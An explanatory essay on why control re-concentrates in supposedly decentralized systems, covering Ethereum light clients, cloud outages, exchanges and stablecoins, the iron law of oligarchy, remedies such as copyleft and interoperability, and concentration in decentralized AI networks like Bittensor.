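Buterin answered within a day or so. According to Fortune (2022), he accepted Marlinspike's criticism of the present but thought it missed where Ethereum was heading. Buterin (2022) wrote on Reddit, in *Ethereum co-founder responds*, that a "properly authenticated" decentralized system was coming and blamed the delay on limited technical resources and funding. He also objected to the word "server" because he thought it lumps together several ideas that people should consider separately.

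The two men's views were closer than they appeared in the exchange. Marlinspike recommended accepting that companies will run the servers and using cryptography so that nobody has to trust those companies. Authenticated answers from the servers would remove much of the need for that trust.

A light client is a program that can check a provider's answers on the user's own device. It downloads only block headers, which are short summaries of blocks. A Bitcoin header is 80 bytes, so a year of headers takes about 4.2 megabytes, compared with about 53 gigabytes for a year of 1-megabyte blocks. Each header includes a fingerprint calculated from a much larger set of data.

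When a provider reports a balance, it also sends a short series of codes, like the Merkle branches that mining pools send to miners. The light client combines the balance with each code in turn and checks the result against the fingerprint in the header. If the provider has changed the balance, the two won't match. In the simplest version, each additional code doubles the number of accounts that can be covered, so 20 codes are enough for a million accounts (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million).

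Some Ethereum light clients now run on very modest hardware. One of them, Helios, is ready to use in about two seconds, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum may finally kill “trust me” wallets in 2026*. Costa Hackspacher, Trautwein and colleagues ran Helios for six hours on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a tiny, cheap computer, and measured an average draw of 0.84 watts (*Quantifying Ethereum Energy Consumption via Network Mapping*, 2026). So weak hardware no longer explains why phones don't check the answers they receive.

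Light clients exist, but more than four years after Marlinspike's essay, most users still don't have one. *Catching the Fly* (2026) states that current mobile wallets still trust other people's copies of the ledger. *Light clients*, a guide on Ethereum's public website, describes building one into a wallet as something developers could do. According to CryptoSlate, the Ethereum Foundation backs a wallet called Kohaku that is due to include Helios.

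Light clients also leave users partly dependent on others. Helios has to start from a recent block that the user accepts on trust, and it still gets some data from a provider, which can refuse to answer and can see what the user asks. A light client would not have fully solved Marlinspike's problem either. His wallet could have confirmed that he owned a particular token, but only if it had been told which token to check, and finding all of a person's NFTs takes an index like OpenSea's.

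In 2017 Buterin dismissed the idea of ordinary people verifying the whole chain as a "mountain man" fantasy. CryptoSlate's *Is your Ethereum at risk?* (2026) reports that he has since withdrawn this, because people who can't verify the chain have to trust an intermediary. He now compares self-verification to a mountain cabin that few people live in but that somebody should keep in good repair. On a forum for Ethereum researchers, participants in a discussion of the proposal *A local-node-favoring delta to the scaling roadmap* consider home computers that would store only the parts of the ledger their owners use, plus a small random share. An option like this can restrain providers even if few people use it, as long as others can switch to it quickly when something goes wrong.

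### When Amazon's cloud failed

The Amazon Web Services outage on October 20, 2025, showed how many blockchain services relied on one cloud company. It lasted 15 hours, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Weiss (2025) reported in *Coinbase, Robinhood down as Amazon outage briefly cripples the internet* that Coinbase and the brokerage Robinhood went down.

When Amazon's cloud went offline, some MetaMask users saw a balance of zero. CryptoSlate's *Why did MetaMask show $0 on Ethereum when AWS went offline?* traces this to Infura, a service that ran on Amazon's cloud and that MetaMask relied on to read the Ethereum ledger. The money was still on the ledger, and anyone with a working Ethereum node at home could have seen the right balance and made a payment.

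Rekt's *We Have a Centralization Issue* (2025) reports that Ethereum and Bitcoin kept adding blocks during the AWS outage, but that six networks built on or around Ethereum, including Base, Optimism and Arbitrum, went offline within minutes. The claim about the six networks may be an exaggeration. Base said only that the outage had reduced its capacity, according to CryptoSlate's *How today’s AWS glitch took down Coinbase*, and people who reached the other networks through Infura could have lost their connection even if the networks were still running.

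Ethereum kept going partly because full copies of its blockchain are spread across many hosts. In June 2026, Costa Hackspacher and colleagues contacted computers on the network and matched their internet addresses to 14 hosting companies.

| Host | Computers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzner | 1,149 | 16.6% |
| Amazon Web Services | 849 | 12.2% |
| OVH | 768 | 11.1% |
| Eleven other listed companies | 523 | 7.5% |
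| No match | 3,645 | 52.6% |

If every unmatched computer had a separate host, the HHI would be only about 550 to 600. The true figure is probably higher, because some unmatched computers must use smaller cloud companies that the researchers didn't list. Other errors raise the estimate. The survey missed computers that don't accept incoming connections, including many home machines, and probably found fewer than half of the total. It also ran from Germany, which may have inflated the shares of two European companies, Hetzner and OVH.

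Amazon's 12 percent is a poor guide to how many people an Amazon failure would affect. The survey counts each computer equally, but one of Infura's machines may answer requests from a huge number of wallets, while a hobbyist's computer serves one household. The survey also doesn't report the stake per computer, so it can't show how many validators would stop voting if one host failed.

Coinbase still depended on Amazon's data centers. In May 2026 one in Northern Virginia overheated, which stopped trading on Coinbase for more than seven hours, according to Protos' *Hot air at AWS causes Coinbase outage* (2026). Coinbase displayed prices hundreds of dollars higher than those on rival exchanges, but customers could not buy or sell.

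### An open network and protected users

Unlike Ana, who has tokens in her wallet, an exchange's customers have balances in the company's books, which the company promises to pay out on request. The exchange holds the keys. If it breaks its promise, customers can't claim the tokens through the blockchain, because the ledger shows only the exchange's addresses.

FTX broke that promise. It was one of the largest exchanges until it collapsed in November 2022, and *Centralized Trust in Decentralized Systems* (Bappy, Cheon and Islam, 2025) puts the resulting losses in the billions of dollars. Bitcoin and Ethereum kept processing payments throughout, so people who had moved their coins to their own wallets could still spend them. Customers who had left their coins with FTX did not hold the keys and had to claim the coins from a bankrupt company.

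Many people knowingly give up their keys. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 13 people, including users, developers and researchers, and analyzed more than 3,000 cryptocurrency discussions on Reddit. They found that users wanted somebody to hold accountable and didn't want sole responsibility for their savings. Newer and less technical users preferred exchanges most strongly. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the worry is reasonable, since nobody can restore a lost key. Bappy and colleagues also cite an analysis of 45,821 wallet app reviews, which found that people often wrongly believed they could reverse a payment.

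Exchanges use their position between users and blockchains in ways customers can't easily resist. Their terms often allow them to freeze accounts or restrict withdrawals, and on the Steem blockchain, exchanges voted with customers' deposits. Customers can choose among several exchanges, but that choice no longer protects them once their exchange fails or blocks withdrawals.

Stablecoin holders have less choice, because each stablecoin normally has a single issuer. If the token's code allows freezing, the issuer can send an instruction that stops an address from moving its tokens, and validators process it like any other valid transaction. A payment filtered under US sanctions only had to wait for a willing validator, but a frozen stablecoin cannot move even if every validator is willing, because its code rejects the transfer. One company can therefore decide whether a person may spend their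 stablecoins, even when the base network is completely open.

The same power can protect people from theft, because an issuer that acts quickly can freeze stolen tokens before the thief sells them and, if the code allows it, issue replacements to the victim. Nobody can do this for stolen ether without changing Ethereum itself. Stablecoin holders therefore get some protection against thieves, but they depend on the issuer's judgment and on what courts or governments can make the issuer do.

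## Why does control concentrate again, and what has limited it?

Exchanges and stablecoin issuers gained power over blockchain users by offering convenience and protection that the networks lacked. Google and Microsoft gained their position in email in much the same way. Similar pressures appear in nearly all the cases so far, and most would exist even if nobody wanted control.

### What pulls control back to a few

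Many costs of running a service barely depend on how many people use it. A spam filter that costs $1 million a year to maintain costs $1 per mailbox for a provider with a million mailboxes, but $100 for one with 10,000. The small provider can't charge its customers $99 more, so it drops the filter, loses money or hands the work to a larger company. Content delivery networks and large miners have a similar cost advantage.

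Size can also make a service more useful, even where it doesn't make it cheaper. Lenders prefer the staking token with the most holders, and traders send their best transactions to block builders who already win often, so a newcomer with equal costs and better software still starts at a disadvantage. Lido's falling share shows that rivals can overcome the advantage of size, although some of the strongest rivals were exchanges that already had millions of customers.

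An open system lets in spammers, thieves and people posing as thousands of users, and keeping them out takes resources. Bitcoin does it by making participation expensive, and Rosenthal's argument about payments and scale starts from that expense. Email providers judge senders by reputation, and the provider that handles the most mail has the most evidence. A small server often looks suspicious because few people have received mail from it, so this defense against abuse also keeps out honest newcomers.

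Defaults concentrate control even when the alternatives cost the same and work as well. MetaMask connects to Infura unless the user chooses another provider, and Mastodon's app steered new users to the largest server. Defaults are the easiest cause of concentration to remove, because a developer who wants to change one can do so in an afternoon.

Emergencies favor concentrated control because a small group can act quickly. In March 2013 a new version of Bitcoin's main program accepted a block that older versions rejected, and the ledger split in two. Developers asked the operators of a few large pools to return to the old version, and the network settled on a single ledger within hours. Coordinating thousands of separate miners would have taken much longer. Concentration helped Bitcoin recover, but it also meant that a handful of people could choose which version of the ledger the network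 kept.

Temporary advantages then become lasting. Zhang and Bojja Venkatakrishnan use "ossification" to describe how a group forms to compete, invests in working together and rarely cooperates with its rivals. Its members come to trust one another and waste less effort, so a new group with the same equipment can't match them. They consider this process healthy in most markets and even necessary for products as complex as smartphones. They also accept that a blockchain without such groups could not be as efficient as an ordinary cloud company, so users would have to value decentralization enough to pay for it.

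Giving everyone a new tool doesn't cancel these advantages, because people who already have power get it too. The blog essay *Why decentralization is always ripe for co-optation* suggests asking whom a technology will help faster. For example, online publishing gave millions of minor writers and musicians an audience while making the biggest stars bigger. The same question applies to any open technology that d/acc supporters want to spread, since a free design for an air tester helps a company with ten factories as well as a village workshop.

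### How a small lead becomes a large one

In *Balance of power*, Buterin argues that actors with more resources can often grow faster in percentage terms, so their lead widens. Suppose a company of size x grows by 5x percent each round. A company of size 2 starts by growing 10 percent a round and a company of size 1 starts by growing 5 percent, and both rates rise as the companies grow.

Suppose the smaller company also benefits from diffusion, the spread of knowledge and technology from leaders to everyone else. In each round, it closes a tenth of the gap that existed at the start of that round by copying products or hiring the leader's former employees.

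| Round | Size ratio without diffusion | Size ratio with diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| 13 | 46 | 5.0 |

A modest amount of copying keeps the ratio almost unchanged over ten rounds. But the last row shows the lead eventually growing rapidly, because the leader's growth rate keeps rising while the smaller company still closes only a tenth of the gap. To offset the leader's advantage, copying would have to increase along with it.

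The result depends heavily on the assumption that size raises the growth rate. If both companies grew by 5 percent regardless of size, the ratio would stay at 2 without diffusion and fall to about 1.2 after ten rounds with diffusion. The assumption also can't hold for long, since by round ten the larger company would be growing by more than 60 percent a round. Real companies run out of customers or become hard to manage, and Foundry's share of Bitcoin mining stopped rising near 30 percent.

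Buterin thinks these limits used to be stronger because large organizations were slow and quarrelsome, and their know-how spread through departing workers and products that anyone could take apart. Automation now makes large organizations easier to run, and a company can sell the use of software without letting buyers see or change how it works. His explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of history, and the email and blockchain figures can't test it because they cover only the recent period.

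Sports leagues offer a longer record. The same blog essay describes a study of American basketball, whose leagues have spent a century adjusting their rules to keep teams evenly matched. Results still became more predictable over the decades. If team A beat team B and B beat C, A became more likely to beat C. The essay concludes that changing the rules once is not enough and that power has to be redistributed regularly, as taxes redistribute money. But predictability is only an indirect measure of the gap between teams, because more scoring chances in each game would also reduce the role of luck, even if the gap stayed the same. The trend also can't show how uneven the leagues would have become without their rules.

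### Why a network of strangers can't pay its way to equality

A blockchain's designers could try to automate this redistribution by paying small participants at a higher rate than large ones. In *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that such a scheme will almost certainly fail if one person can pose as many people at no extra cost.

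Their ideal, full decentralization, requires many participants with equal power. A participant's power includes resources that others have delegated to them, so a pool operator counts as powerful even without owning any machines. Looser versions let the most powerful participant have up to a chosen multiple of the others' power, or leave the weakest participants out of the comparison.

The proof depends on a "Sybil cost", which is how much more one person must pay to run several accounts than several people would pay to run one each. A fee or puzzle for each new account doesn't create a Sybil cost, because the total is the same for one rich person with 100 accounts as for 100 people with one each. Imposing a Sybil cost requires some way to know that the accounts share an owner.

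A network could try to narrow the gap between rich and poor participants by paying people according to the square root of their resources, but a rich participant could earn more by dividing their resources among many accounts. A large token holder can defeat quadratic voting in the same way.

The designers could respond by cutting everyone's rewards as the number of accounts rises. Splitting would no longer be profitable, but people would earn more by combining their resources under one operator, as miners do in pools. A rule that gives nobody a reason to split or combine must pay the same for a + b units in one account as for a units in one account and b units in another, so it must pay in proportion to resources.

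Proportional payment preserves whatever inequality the network starts with. If everyone reinvests the same share of their earnings, a person with 10,000 times as much as another will, on average, still have 10,000 times as much years later. Only luck can close the gap, and the best a designer can do is pay small participants small amounts often and the largest participant large amounts rarely. Even then, the gap closes only if the largest participant goes unpaid for an extremely long time.

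Kwon and colleagues estimated by simulation that a starting resource gap of 10,000 to 1 has less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever closing, even if one win could increase the richest participant's resources by a tenth. Real gaps can be larger. In Slush Pool, a Bitcoin mining pool, the most powerful miner had nearly 16,000 times as much computing power as the median miner and more than 130 million times as much as the weakest.

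They also found networks where power only appeared to be evenly distributed. Some blockchains let token holders elect a fixed number of delegates who take equal turns adding blocks. GXChain had 21 delegates in 2018, but one account had created 16 of them and another had created the other 5. On Asch, 80 of the 87 active delegates had names in two numbered series. These 80 had received their starting funds from a few shared addresses and later sent money to the same address at almost the same time, which suggests a single owner.

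The theorem describes inequality that persists without growing. It assumes that participants seek profit, reinvest at the same rate and begin with very unequal wealth. For concentration to increase, larger participants must also earn more per unit, as they do when everyone pays the same fixed cost to run a computer. Arnosti and Weinberg's miners with cheaper power are a separate case, because their advantage comes from lower costs per unit.

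Equality is also a stricter standard than d/acc needs. Suppose 100 operators in a network have 0.9 percent of the power each and another 1,000 have 0.01 percent each. The largest operators are 90 times as powerful as the smallest, yet it would take 56 operators to form a majority. The theorem doesn't rule out such a network, but it implies that rewards alone can't be relied on to produce one from an unequal start.

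Payment may be unnecessary where people have other reasons to take part. The researchers mention BitTorrent and Tor, a volunteer network that hides its users' locations, but note that neither requires participants to commit computing power or money as a blockchain does. On Nano, a currency that pays no rewards, at least 37 of the 64 operators had outside motives such as running a payment business. Those 37 held about 80 percent of the power. Power was still unequal without rewards, with two operators holding about 45 percent.

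Engineers have tried to make mining power harder to concentrate. One proposed type of mining puzzle lets whoever solves it steal the reward from the pool operator, which should deter operators from sharing work. But a company can still own the machines and rent out their output, and many customers already accept the risk that such a company will cheat them. Another proposal requires human labor for each block, because people differ less in how fast they can solve puzzles than in how many machines they own. But a rich participant can still hire workers.

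Zhang and Bojja Venkatakrishnan argue that remedies such as square-root voting only manage symptoms. They propose rewarding people for working with many different partners over time and penalizing groups whose members work only with each other. Each account would slowly earn an importance score that is hard to transfer, so inventing fake partners should bring little benefit. Their evidence is a mathematical model of what participants would gain, which cannot show whether a network built this way would attract users.

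A trusted body that checks identities would solve the problem directly, because it could forbid second accounts or charge more for them. But it would also give the network a center, and the people who run it might not stay answerable to everyone else.

### Does every organization become an oligarchy?

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels concluded that control becomes concentrated in every large organization. He studied Europe's socialist parties and trade unions because organizations devoted to equality should have been the most likely to stay democratic, and he found that a few leaders controlled them anyway.

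Michels attributed this to how large organizations work, not to bad character. Thousands of members can't negotiate a contract or edit a newspaper together, so they appoint people to do it. Those people gain skill, information and contacts that ordinary members lack, and most members are glad to leave the work to them. In time the leaders depend on the organization for their income and status, and they begin to put its survival ahead of its original aims. He called this the iron law of oligarchy.

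Wikis, websites that volunteers write together, let researchers test the law because the software records every edit. On wikis hosted by the company Wikia, anyone could open an account, but only administrators had formal authority. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) analyzed 683 of the largest of these wikis, from Wikia's founding in 2004 to April 2010, and compared what happened as each gained contributors.

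Growth made the leadership harder to enter. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of contributors (about 2.7 times as many people, if the logarithm is natural) reduced the odds of adding a new administrator by 19 percent. A 1 percent rise in the number of accounts was associated with about 3 percent more administrative edits by administrators, after adjusting for the total amount of administrative work. Administrators also reversed 5 percent more edits by experienced members for each 1 percent rise in accounts. These reversals are the most worrying result because they affected established contributors, not just vandals or beginners.

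Shaw and Hill consider this strong evidence for Michels, and for wikis of this kind it probably is. It doesn't establish an iron law, because the figures are averages and some of the wikis stayed more democratic than others. A large wiki may also need fewer new administrators because it already has enough, and reversing an edit can protect readers from a mistake. The researchers didn't directly measure whether the administrators' interests had diverged from everyone else's.

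Evidence from other organizations is mixed. An earlier study of Wikipedia by Piotr Konieczny came to a less pessimistic conclusion. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) says it is still unclear whether open-source software projects follow conventional power structures. The best-known exception to Michels is the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two organized parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other, so members who disliked the leaders could vote for people who already knew how to run the union.

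Voss and Sherman (2000), in *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy*, found that some entrenched local unions in the United States later changed course. A crisis had usually brought in new leaders, some with experience in other movements, and the national union had pressed for change. So a higher authority can sometimes make a smaller organization more open.

Members of digital projects can often also protect themselves in a way that Michels's party members couldn't, by copying the project and leaving. Steem's users did this when they founded Hive. But copying the software doesn't bring along everyone's contacts or money, which often keep people from leaving. The most useful legal remedies have tried to make such things easier to move or share.

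### Making technology spread

Buterin's answer to the growth problem is mandatory diffusion, which means requiring leading companies to share some of what gives them their lead, without the state taking them over or choosing new leaders. His examples include the EU's rule that phones use a common charging port and limits on contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most such contracts, but a federal court in Texas blocked the rule before it took effect, and the agency later stopped defending it.

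Copyleft licenses, which he also favors, use copyright to keep software open. The best known, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone use and change a program, but requires anyone who distributes a changed version to offer its source code on the same terms. Linux, the operating system core that runs most servers and every Android phone, uses this license. Competing companies have contributed to Linux for decades, partly because none of them can legally distribute a closed version of the others' work.

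The license has a gap that mattered more as software moved online. A cloud company that changes a program and runs it on its own servers can keep the changes secret, because it hasn't distributed the program. A stricter version of the license, published in 2007, covers this use, but many companies avoid programs that carry it. Google also controls much of Android, even though Linux remains open, because many apps depend on Google's proprietary services. Copyleft has kept the code it covers open for more than 30 years, but control has moved to the servers and services around that code.

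Number portability lets phone customers keep their number when they change companies. US mobile customers gained this right in 2003, ten years after businesses with toll-free 800 numbers did. Brian Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that prices for toll-free service fell after the change. Portability did not stop phone companies from merging, and three national networks now serve most US mobile customers. The right to leave improved customers' terms more than it spread the market among more companies, as was also the case for people who own their email domain.

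Antitrust cases have sometimes opened technology directly. In 1956 the US government settled a case against the Bell telephone monopoly on condition that it license its existing patents without charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that inventors then built more on Bell's patents, especially at young and small companies. The increase occurred outside the telephone equipment business, because Bell still dominated that market and could shut out competitors.

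A second case broke up the monopoly in 1984 and created seven regional phone companies. By the end of 2006, six of the seven had merged into two. Customers had gained cheaper long-distance calls and more choice of equipment in the meantime, but a single breakup did not keep the industry dispersed.

The EU's Digital Markets Act addresses the power of a large messaging service to cut off others, which Google used when it left the open chat network XMPP. Since March 2024, WhatsApp has had to connect with other messaging services that request it and meet its security requirements. The requirement first covered messages between two people and extends later to groups and calls. Meta announced its first two partners, the small services BirdyChat and Haiket, only in November 2025. Signal and Threema, which compete on privacy, had said they would not connect because doing so could weaken their protections.

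This slow start suggests that a right to connect isn't enough when the large service has most of the users and sets the technical conditions. It is too early to call the duty a failure, since a small service now has a way to reach WhatsApp's users.

Competitors sometimes build compatible products without permission. In 1982 Compaq built a computer that ran the IBM PC's software after its engineers recreated a key piece of IBM's code without copying it. Other companies followed, and IBM lost control of its own design. Most of the resulting power went to Intel and Microsoft, which supplied the chips and operating system for nearly all the copies.

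The writer Cory Doctorow calls this practice adversarial interoperability. It is harder when the incumbent runs a live service, because the incumbent can change the service after a competitor has connected to it. Compaq's engineers didn't have to worry that IBM would change computers it had already sold. In December 2023 an app called Beeper Mini let Android users exchange messages through Apple's iMessage, and Apple blocked it within days. Apple said it was protecting its users' security and privacy, a reason outsiders can't easily confirm or dismiss.

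| Remedy | What it opened | Where control remained or moved | What the state had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleft | Source code of programs such as Linux | Cloud services and proprietary apps | Enforce copyright when someone sues |
| Number portability | Choice of phone company | A few national networks | Order companies to transfer numbers |
| Bell patent settlement | Inventions useful in other industries | Telephone service and equipment | Sue the monopoly and impose terms |
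| EU messaging duty | Access to WhatsApp's users | WhatsApp | Name the companies covered and supervise them |
| Unpermitted interoperability | Computers compatible with IBM's | Intel and Microsoft | Allow reverse engineering |

### Who can make a powerful company share?

All five remedies relied on a state in some way, and three needed officials to give a company direct orders and be able to punish it for refusing. This is awkward for d/acc, whose supporters want protection that doesn't increase the power of central authorities.

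The difficulty is smaller if the state's role is narrow. An official who enforces number portability doesn't decide which phone company a person should use, and a judge who enforces a copyleft license doesn't control the software. Rules like these give power to customers and competitors. Officials have more discretion when they choose which companies count as gatekeepers, as they do in the EU, and a government could misuse that discretion to favor domestic firms. A government could also decline to act, especially if it benefits from having only a few companies to supervise.

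In some cases, concentration was limited without government action. Miners left GHash.io when it grew too large, and Ethereum's supporters persuaded many validators to stop using Prysm. These efforts worked where people could see the concentration and switch easily. Ethereum's supporters needed another campaign after Lighthouse grew to more than half of the network.

Powerful companies can take the state's place. Encrypted web traffic spread partly because Google's Chrome browser began labeling unencrypted pages "not secure" in 2018. Encryption took power away from network operators, as the designers of HTTPS intended, but the labeling worked because Chrome had so many users that Google alone could pressure almost every website.

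Nathan Schneider, a media scholar who edited Buterin's collection *Proof of Stake*, argues in *Decentralization: An Incomplete Ambition* (2019) that people use the word "decentralization" to draw attention to the part of a system they have dispersed and away from the parts where power is gathering. He wants anyone who uses the word to expect new centers of power and plan how to hold them accountable. Elections, published accounts, antitrust law and cooperative ownership are ways to do this without dispersing a system's machinery.

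Schneider's approach addresses a weakness in purely technical remedies. If Infura handles most wallets' requests because its service is good and cheap, a rule about what it must disclose may help users more than another protocol that few of them adopt. Schneider's approach also suits emergencies, since an elected team can act quickly and answer for its decision afterward. On this view, the problem with Bitcoin's 2013 repair was that users had no formal way to judge the people who made it.

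The main objection comes from Michels, who studied parties where control concentrated despite elections and published rules. Accountability also needs someone strong enough to enforce it. In Buterin's account, the OpenAI board had formal authority over its chief executive and still lost to him. Dispersed systems have the advantage of working even when the responsible institution fails. For example, someone who runs their own copy of Ethereum's ledger can check whether Infura gave a false balance without relying on a regulator.

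Debian, a volunteer project that has published a free operating system since 1993, combines the two approaches. Its roughly 1,000 voting members elect a leader every year and can overrule or remove that leader by general vote. Anyone may copy the whole system and start a rival project, as the founders of Ubuntu did. Fewer than half of the members usually vote in leadership elections, but that is far higher than turnout in most DAOs, and nobody can buy a second vote. To prevent one person from posing as several members, existing members confirm each newcomer's identity, traditionally by meeting in person and checking a passport.

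## Is decentralized AI concentrating too?

Debian's volunteers can maintain an operating system with ordinary computers and spare time. Training a capable AI model also takes expensive chips, so somebody has to spend a lot of money before there is a model to share. Four kinds of project call themselves decentralized AI, and each distributes a different part of the work.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its answers) are public. On-device AI runs on a person's own phone or computer, so no company has to see the questions. In distributed training, machines in many places build one model together. A token-rewarded network pays people in its own cryptocurrency for AI work, such as training models or answering questions.

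| | Who supplies the chips | Who pays | Who makes the base model | How users get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | The developer for training, then users or cloud companies | Technology companies and their investors | The developer | Mostly the website Hugging Face |
| On-device AI | The user | The user for the device, a developer for the training | Usually an open-weight developer | Hugging Face, app stores or device makers |
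| Distributed training | Scattered participants, mostly with Nvidia chips | Start-ups, investors and sometimes token buyers | The participants, or an open-weight developer | Mostly Hugging Face |
| Token-rewarded networks | Participants who want to earn tokens | People who buy the tokens | Varies with the task, often an open-weight developer | The network's own apps |

Many projects in the last three rows start from somebody else's open-weight model. For example, the start-up Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 with the help of more than 800 machines, but it started from QwQ-32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The example is from *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI.

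### How Bittensor assigns rewards

Bittensor, the best-known token-rewarded network, is a blockchain modeled partly on Bitcoin, and its token, TAO, has the same limit of 21 million. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the network first issued one TAO every 12 seconds, and that amount halves as the total approaches the limit. The network consists of "subnets", each a market for one kind of AI work. Miners do the work, and validators score it. Each subnet's owner gets 18 percent of its rewards, miners get 41 percent, and validators share the other 41 percent with people who delegate tokens to them.

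A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake. To stop a few validators from inflating a friend's score, the software finds the highest score supported by validators with at least half of the stake and lowers any higher score to that level.

Suppose three validators with 60, 30 and 10 percent of the stake give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Validators with only 40 percent of the stake scored the miner above 0.2, so the software cuts all three scores to 0.2, and the miner's stake-weighted score falls from 0.45 to 0.2. If the largest validator gives another miner 0.9 and the other two give that miner 0.1, the software leaves all three scores unchanged, and the second miner's weighted score is 0.58. The rule therefore limits validators who together hold a minority of the stake, but doesn't limit a single validator who holds most of it.

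*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined nearly two years of daily records from 121,567 wallets in 64 Bittensor subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake and received 24 percent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held a majority of the stake. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they have some interest in a critical result.

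Including miners makes the stake look more concentrated, because miners can work with little stake of their own. Among validators alone, the richest 1 percent held 66 percent of the stake in the median subnet. The apparent concentration also depends on the statistic, as it did for Uniswap's token. The Gini coefficient for stake averaged 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, but the median HHI was about 890, below the threshold for moderate concentration. About 11 equal holders would produce the same HHI, and six of them would have a majority.

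Lui and Sun also found that stake predicts rewards much better than performance does. Miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with "trust", a score that reflects validators' opinions. They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. This is convincing for validators, because their stake is part of the reward formula. But the formula doesn't include a miner's own stake, so the correlation for miners may arise because successful miners keep their earnings staked. "Trust" also isn't an independent measure of the quality of a miner's work.

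Some of the results favor Bittensor. Subnets with more wallets had a lower HHI, as did older ones, whose HHI leveled off near 800 after about six months. The opposite happened among Ethereum's block builders, though the Bittensor comparison leaves out any subnets that had failed.

Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile. In their simulation, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2 percent to about 20 percent. A large holder could evade the cap by splitting tokens among many wallets, which is also a weakness of quadratic voting.

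Bittensor has since changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided the shares. Each subnet now has its own token, and investors influence the subnet's share by buying and selling that token. According to Learn Bittensor, the project's guide, the formula uses average token prices, except from November 2025 to June 2026, when it used flows of money. More people can now influence the shares, but a rich investor can still raise a subnet's share by buying its token. Lui and Sun's data ends the day before the February 2025 change, so it is unclear whether the new system has made stake or rewards less concentrated.

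### Three keys and a departure

Control over Bittensor's rules is far more concentrated than its stake. Three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation authorize software upgrades and other privileged changes, according to *Governance*, part of the project's documentation. As of mid-2026, holders of Bittensor's token, TAO, had no on-chain vote. Only approved computers can add blocks, according to Bittensor's *Chain consensus*, and owning TAO doesn't qualify anyone to run one. The project plans to choose these computers by stake, perhaps within a year, but has set no firm date.

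Bittensor's *Governance* page (2024) promised a gradual move from the foundation to community ownership. At the time, a majority of a "Senate" of the largest validators had to approve proposals. The developers later removed the Senate from the software, which left fewer formal checks on the foundation.

A replacement has been designed but is not yet in use. Only about 20 selected people could submit proposals. The three key holders would vote on each proposal first, and then up to 32 large validators and subnet owners would review it. It would take effect unless at least 51 percent of the reviewers opposed it. Until the new system starts, Bittensor appears to fail the "Minimum Decentralization Test" that Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias proposed for blockchains, because one foundation controls changes to the software.

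In April 2026 Covenant AI, one of Bittensor's most prominent developers, left in protest. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the three-key arrangement "decentralization theatre" and said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled it. He also accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets and removing its power to moderate its own community channels. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that TAO fell 15 percent within two hours and that Steeves responded without addressing the claims. He said Bittensor would tie ownership of a subnet to how long its team commits to keeping its tokens locked.

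Dare's accusations are one side of a business dispute, and some users criticized Covenant for leaving its own community without warning. But Bittensor's documentation confirms that the three keys exist and that token holders can't overrule the people who hold them.

### How training over the internet works

A month before it left, Covenant AI published a large model trained by scattered participants. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a data center update one another several times a second. Home connections are much too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days per step and 5,000 years in total.

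Engineers get around this by having participants communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains a separate copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the total change. Participants can also round the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined all of these. Every 30 steps, each participant divided the changes into blocks of up to 4,096 numbers and sent the 64 largest from each. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a full block took 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send every number at 32 bits. Sharing only once every 30 steps brings the total reduction to a factor of about 4,400. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time, then communicated for about 70 seconds.

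These shortcuts make training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy of the model to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computing as a run in a data center to get the same result.

### The distance to the frontier

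Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The table uses the same rule for the other two distributed runs and Epoch AI's estimates for the rest.

| Model | How its developer trained it | Computing relative to Covenant-72B |
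|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Over the internet, approved participants | 0.13 |
| Consilience, first run (Nous Research) | Over the internet, approved participants | 0.6 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | Over the internet, open to anyone with the hardware | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open-weight) | Conventional training | 12 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, closed) | Conventional training | 140 |
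| Grok 4 (xAI, closed) | Conventional training | 1,050 |

Epoch AI considers its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Both models were released in the summer of 2025, so the gap to the newest closed models may be larger.

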